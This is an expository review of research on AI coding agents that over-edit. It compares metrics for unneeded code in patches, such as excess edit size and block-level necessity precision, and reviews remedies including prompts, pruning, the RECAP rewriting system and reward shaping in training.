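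Human judgements suggest that such cases are the exception. Expert ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores (rank correlation 0.72). Zhu and colleagues also showed three developers 100 pairs of passing repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. When a majority agreed, they preferred the repair with the smaller excess edit size 94.8% of the time. In a separate audit of 100 passing repairs with large edits, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear.

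Excess edit size is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a patch changed too much. But the people in these studies judged finished patches, which often don't show whether the model understood the fault before it started editing.

### Memory, habit and missing diagnoses

A model might also over-edit because it remembers the published solution and writes that out instead of repairing the code it was given. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested for this by having language models rewrite the correct solutions without changing what they did, then planting faults in the rewritten versions. A model that reproduced the published solution from memory would then change many more lines, so its precision should have dropped.

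Instead, average precision rose from 73.0% to 76.5% when the same model reworded the code and planted the faults, and to 75.8% when different models did. The pass rate stayed within 1.4 points of its original value. Memory of the exact code is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of over-editing. Because the task descriptions stayed the same, models may still recognise the task and already know a general method for solving it.

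Current models rarely have trouble finding faults in programs this short. In tests by Daxerer and colleagues, agents located nearly every planted one-line fault just by reading the code. Those agents were newer than the models in the main results here, and were told that each program had exactly one fault. GPT-5.1-Codex had up to four harder faults to find and probably missed more. But its precision was far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's at the same pass rate, which is easier to explain by different editing habits than by a large difference in the ability to find faults.

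Training experiments also suggest that over-editing is largely a habit. Zhu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. A failed repair earned −0.2. A passing repair earned:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit size

A passing repair with an excess of more than 0.3 therefore earned less than a failure. The researchers tested the trained model on kinds of fault that it had not seen in training:

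| Reward used in training | Pass rate | Excess edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The model's score on a general programming benchmark rose only slightly, from 32.6% before training to 33.2% after. On real Java bugs from Defects4J, the trained model's excess edit size fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference that a model can learn rather than a new coding skill. The Defects4J result fits this conclusion well, because the edits became smaller but the model did not repair more bugs. The result on planted faults is less clear, since training a model to make small, correct repairs may also make it better at finding faults.

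None of these experiments directly measured whether a model could find the fault. The researchers could have asked each model to name the faulty lines before repairing them and checked whether models with low precision named the wrong ones. Without that comparison, low precision is good evidence of over-editing but weak evidence that a model failed to find the fault.

### Repairs that fix every fault and still fail

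Over-editing can also turn a successful repair into a failure. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examines failing patches that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted fault but introduced a new one. In 31.4%, it had fixed only some of the faults and made no unnecessary changes. In the remaining 29.4%, it had missed faults and also made unnecessary changes.

All three groups have a pass rate of zero. The models in the last group fixed every fault in the program but failed because they also made an unnecessary edit. For these patches, a low pass rate would understate how well the models diagnosed the faults, as much as a high one can overstate it when a model rewrites the whole program.

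Some new faults may also get past the tests. The researchers submitted 216 passing patches for contest problems to LeetCode's official judge, which runs a larger hidden set of tests, and it rejected four. Those four had an average precision of 25%, compared with 45% for the accepted patches. That would fit with heavier editing creating more chances for mistakes, but four rejections are too few to establish the link, and nearly all the heavily edited patches in the sample worked.

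## Unneeded code in repository patches

When researchers plant a fault, they know which lines have to change to undo it, but they don't have this information for a real bug in a large project. Goel and colleagues therefore checked agents' patches for unneeded code by removing one piece at a time and rerunning the tests. They found far less than the results on short programs would suggest, though part of the difference comes from how they counted.

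### Removing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues collected 7,660 successful trajectories from 18 models, all running in the command-line agent GitHub Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages that mostly involve building features rather than repairing bugs.

They split each patch into blocks. A block is a run of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one block. If only one unchanged line separates two runs, they form a single block. The software restored the old lines of one block, left the rest of the patch in place and ran the benchmark's tests. If a test failed, the block was needed. The score for a patch is:

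necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

Suppose an agent corrects the sign in the profit function and also adds a check at the top:

```python
def best_profit(prices):
    if prices is None:                        # added
        raise ValueError("no prices given")   # added
    lowest = prices[0]
    best = 0
    for price in prices[1:]:
        best = max(best, price - lowest)      # corrected
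        lowest = min(lowest, price)
    return best
```

This patch has two blocks. Restoring the plus sign makes the tests fail, but removing the check does not, so the necessity precision is 1/2.

SWE-bench's grading software resets the test files before it runs them, so removing a test that the agent wrote cannot change the result. Goel and colleagues therefore used only blocks of code for their main measure, leaving out tests, documentation, comments and configuration. They scored the developers' patches the same way, because developers also write code that the tests don't need.

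### Longer patches, but mostly necessary code

On SWE-bench Verified, the size of agents' patches relative to developers' depends on which lines are included:

| Lines counted | Agent's changed lines for each line the developer changed (median model) |
|---|---|
| All lines | 2.33 |
| All lines outside test files | 1.09 |
| Blocks of code only | 0.86 |

Only 21% of the extra blocks were code. Tests made up 61%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. The figure of 2.33 also exaggerates the difference, because SWE-bench's reference patches leave out the developers' tests. If an agent and a developer make the same fix and add the same test, the agent's patch looks longer.

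The same problem affects an earlier comparison in *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026). In successful patches from 28 repair systems, the median system changed 122% more lines than the developers. Tests and leftover scripts explain much of the excess in the most extreme systems, but five systems had no such files in their successful patches and still changed 18% to 98% more lines. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers averaged the ratios task by task, which gives a lot of weight to bugs with one-line fixes.

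For code alone, agents had a mean necessity precision of 88.7% in Goel and colleagues' study, compared with 86.4% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, and four showed no significant difference. The other three left more, and all were versions of Google's Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, agents scored 79.7% and developers 78.5%, and code made up 58% of the extra blocks.

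These averages understate how much unneeded code patches contain. A patch with a single block of code always scores 100%, because removing that block removes the whole repair, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. Among patches with at least two blocks, the averages fall to about 75% for agents and 73% for developers. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' are unnecessary for passing the tests.

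Goel and colleagues also traced each block to the last step that had changed it and used a language model to label that step's purpose. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and 11% while revising it. Only 4% came from exploring the project, reproducing the failure or trying out ideas. Unneeded code is therefore rarely leftover debugging code. An agent might add it because it is uncertain about the bug's cause or because it habitually writes defensive code, but the labels do not distinguish between these explanations.

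### A stricter check reverses the comparison

A block can be useful even if removing it makes no test fail. Goel and colleagues looked for such blocks by having GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's patch.

Removing the block changed the program's behaviour for 89% of the unneeded blocks checked this way. For example, passing `None` to the profit function raises a `ValueError` with the check for missing prices and a `TypeError` without it. The one-character fix also gives a `TypeError`, so the extra block changes behaviour that was not described in the bug report.

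For 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, which suggests that the block did something the developer also wanted. For 44.6%, it behaved like the agent's patch without the block. Another 8.4% gave mixed results or matched neither version, and the remaining 11.5% had no effect that the scripts could detect.

The comparison with developers depends on which of these blocks count as needed:

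| A code block is needed if removing it… | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a benchmark test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour shared with the developer's patch | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 points |
| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour the scripts check | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 points |

Under the second rule, 12 models scored significantly below developers and none scored above them. But this rule favours developers, because any behaviour that a developer's block adds is by definition part of the developer's patch, while an agent's block has to match the developer's choices. The third rule removes that advantage, and the agents again score slightly higher than developers.

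The results are consistent with each other if agents write little code that does nothing, but write more code than developers do, and the extra code has effects the developer did not choose. Some of those effects may be sensible alternatives to the developer's choices. The results do not support a general claim that agents write cleaner repairs than people, because that conclusion depends on tests that miss much of what the code does.

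### Necessity and pass rate

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's pass rate barely predicts how much unneeded code it writes. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between pass rate and necessity precision was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 80.6% and 81.4% of the tasks, but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per solved task and Gemini left 1.23.

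On DeepSWE, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared models on the same tasks, so little of it is explained by stronger models solving harder tasks, which might need more complicated patches. On long feature-building tasks, the extra code may help a model meet requirements it is not shown.

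### What a block can hide

In an appendix, Goel and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a minimal patch: the smallest patch that passes, the smallest change in behaviour that meets a specification, or a patch from which no single block can be removed. Necessity precision uses the last meaning because it takes only one test run per block. A patch can therefore score 100% even when a much smaller repair exists. Goel and colleagues also list sensitivity to block size and interactions between blocks as weaknesses.

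Interactions between blocks of code can make the score too high or too low. If an agent adds an unnecessary helper function and a call to it elsewhere, removing only the helper makes the program crash, so the helper counts as needed. If two blocks each prevent the same failure, removing either one alone does not cause it, so both count as unneeded even though the repair requires one of them.

Block size matters more for regeneration. The researchers had planned to test individual statements but switched to blocks of lines, which work in any programming language and are easy to restore exactly. A function rewritten from top to bottom therefore counts as one block, and that block counts as needed because restoring the old function brings the bug back.

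The rewritten profit function, which adds up day-to-day price changes, shows the effect. It replaces all five lines between the function's name and its `return` statement with four new ones. Edit precision, the line-based score from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, gives it credit for three of its five edited lines, or one without the benchmark's tolerance. The table compares it with three other repairs, including the earlier one that corrected two faults and added six lines of checks:

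| Repair | Lines edited | Edit precision | Blocks | Necessity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the sign | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Changes the sign and checks for `None` | 3 | 33% | 2 | 50% |
| Rewrites the function | 5 | 60% (20% with no tolerance) | 1 | 100% |
| Corrects two faults and adds six lines of checks | 8 | 25% | 2 | 100% |

The last repair gets a perfect necessity score because every unneeded check is next to a correction or one unchanged line away from it. Removing either block also removes a correction, so the tests fail.

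Much of the apparent disagreement between the two lines of research comes from how they measure unneeded code. In the single-function experiments, researchers count the lines or tokens changed beyond a known correction. Goel and colleagues count separate blocks of code that can be removed without making the tests fail, and compare the result with developers' patches, which also contain extra code. A model that behaves the same way in both settings can therefore do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

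The two settings may also lead models to behave differently. In single-function benchmarks, the model usually returns a complete program, so writing new code takes no more output than copying the old code. An agent in a repository normally edits existing files, so a small change takes less output than a large one.

The line counts suggest that agents did not usually regenerate whole functions in the repository patches. If they had routinely done so to fix small faults, they should have changed many more lines than the developers, but the median model changed fewer. Of the code blocks that Goel and colleagues could compare, 82% were in a function that the developer had also changed, which is reasonable evidence that the agents had found the relevant code or remembered where it was.

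### When a larger patch is worse

A reviewer has to read every changed line and work out whether it is safe. Goel and colleagues cite research on human programmers in which larger changes took longer to review and were more likely to contain defects, though that research cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of task difficulty. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers reject large patches more for unnecessary changes mixed in with the fix than for their length. Maintainers who reviewed patches for METR also rejected some working ones because of code quality.

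Unneeded code is also poorly tested. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small faults in code that agents had written for 271 tasks. The benchmark's tests caught 83.4% of the faults in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code, where the agents' own tests also caught 31.2%. Mistakes in unneeded code are therefore more likely to reach users, and reviewers cannot safely skip it because most unneeded blocks change behaviour.

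Added tests are the clearest benefit of larger patches. The tests that agents added caught 68.1% of all the planted faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The added tests also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed. However, in 52% of the patches with tests, the agent wrote all the tests after its last necessary code change. Such tests may simply record what the patch does, including behaviour that nobody requested. The trajectory showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only 8.7% of these patches.

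Restructuring can be worthwhile too. On SWE-bench Pro, only about half of the code blocks in the developers' own patches were needed to pass the tests. A very small patch can be the wrong choice, as when an agent leaves faulty code in place and adds a condition to avoid it. Removing the faulty code would make the patch larger but the program simpler.

People generally prefer smaller patches, but the evidence is less independent than it looks. In *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators compared pairs of passing patches for 50 real Java bugs. Their choices mostly agreed with a measure of edit size, but they had been instructed to prefer patches that avoided unnecessary changes. The experiment therefore supports the measure more than it supports small patches. None of these comparisons tracked which repairs were easier to maintain later.

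### Asking for smaller edits

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, this request made edits smaller and pass rates slightly higher. It also reduced added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard the branches and nesting make code to follow. For smaller open-weight models, the request cut the average excess edit size from 0.176 to 0.121 and raised the pass rate from 78.8% to 82.8%.

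Yang and colleagues added "with the minimal change" to the prompt for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open-weight model. Its pass rate on Defects4J rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average number of characters changed in a passing repair also rose, from 143 to 149. The averages cover different sets of solved bugs, so the small increase means little, but there was no sign of a large reduction.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, measured how often a first attempt both passed and edited no more lines than the reference repair. Asking GPT-4 for minimal changes raised its score on Python functions from 52.2% to 62.6%. In Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the same request raised the score from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the overall pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Asking for smaller edits can therefore lead to fewer correct repairs, though GPT-4 is a much older model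 than those Zhu and colleagues tested.

For whole projects, the evidence is weaker. Luo and colleagues grouped the 28 repair systems by their instructions. Patches averaged 209% larger than the developers' for systems told explicitly to make minimal changes, 191% larger for systems with no such instruction, and 50% larger for systems with only an indirect hint. Luo and colleagues conclude that prompts have little influence on patch size, but the systems also differed in their models, tools and working methods. A designer might have added the instruction because the system was already writing long patches. Goel and colleagues planned a direct test of preservation prompts on repository tasks but did not run it.

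### Cutting a patch down afterwards

An agent can also finish the repair first and remove unneeded code later. In a self-audit, Goel and colleagues showed a model its own finished patch, or one by a closely related model, and asked it to drop any change it could not justify. In pruning, software removed each block of the patch in turn and left it out if the tests still passed. Pruning could not use the benchmark's hidden tests for the bug, so it used the agent's own tests, alone or with the project's existing tests.

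Both methods were scored with the stricter definition of unneeded code, which takes the developer's behaviour into account:

| Method | Unneeded code blocks found | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

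Pruning found nearly twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removed was needed. Most of these mistakes involved behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests covered.

The 89.1% figure overstates how safe pruning is. The method processed only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, because the others had no suitable test command or failed an initial check. Of those 2,495, 1,468 had a single block of code, which the software was never allowed to remove. The patches that pruning broke must therefore all be among the other 1,027, and about a quarter of those stopped working.

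Removing code only when the self-audit and pruning agreed was much safer. Of the patches where both were available, 98.3% still worked, but the combination found only 27.1% of the unneeded code. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed raised necessity precision only from 70.0% to 71.0%, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

Luo and colleagues instead trained a separate model to rewrite finished patches. Their system, RECAP, gives a 27-billion-parameter model the bug report, the relevant code and the patch, and the model returns a shorter patch. The model can restructure code as well as delete it. In one example, it replaced four nearly identical `if` statements with a loop.

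The researchers used RECAP to shorten patches from four repair systems. On average, the original patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches, and the shortened ones changed 4% more. The four systems had solved 1,300 tasks in total. RECAP broke 93 of those repairs but fixed 121 patches that had failed, for a net gain of 28. When the researchers simply prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the same patches, each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks.

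Luo and colleagues take the newly fixed patches as evidence that excess code had been causing failures. That may be true for some of them, but RECAP's model also receives the bug report and can write a different fix, so each task gets a second attempt. A control in which the same model tried again without having to shorten the patch would help separate the two effects. The largest gains in the paper, 23 to 42 tasks per system, come from a version that chooses between the old and new patches using the benchmark's tests, which a developer working on a new bug would not have.

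### Training models to edit less

Training may partly cause over-editing. Ke and colleagues trained small models with reinforcement learning, at first rewarding them only when a repair passed. As training went on, the models' repairs passed more often but their edits grew, until the average edit amounted to more than 60% of the program's line count.

They then added a penalty for large edits. A failed repair earns 0, and a passing one earns:

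reward = 1 − β × size penalty

The penalty lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the edit compares with the model's other passing repairs of the same program. An edit of average size has a penalty of 0.5, and β sets how much the penalty matters. It applies only when enough of the attempts pass, so that the model does not learn to make tiny edits that fail. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

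| Reward used in training | Python: passed | Python: passed with a minimal edit | Verilog: passed | Verilog: passed with a minimal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Passing only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Passing and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the pass-only reward, the Verilog pass rate rose by 11 points while the share of minimal repairs fell by 28 points. The size penalty kept the higher pass rate and made nearly all passing Verilog repairs minimal. That last result may overstate the penalty's effect, because the training and test programs came from the same dataset and both had artificial faults.

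Yang and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate corrections, using pairs of faulty and corrected programs. They gave code that was the same in both versions twice the usual weight in training, so the model learned to copy whatever did not need to change. With the rest of the training unchanged, the extra weight raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's pass rate on Defects4J from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111 characters to 81.

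Models trained by imitation can also generalise poorly. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy minimal repairs, it fixed 93.2% of faults of the kinds seen in training but only 45.8% of faults of new kinds. Its score on a general programming benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for small edits avoided both problems.

These experiments used small models and mostly short programs. To apply the idea to repository agents, Goel and colleagues suggest removing unneeded blocks from successful patches before using them as training examples. They have not yet tested this.
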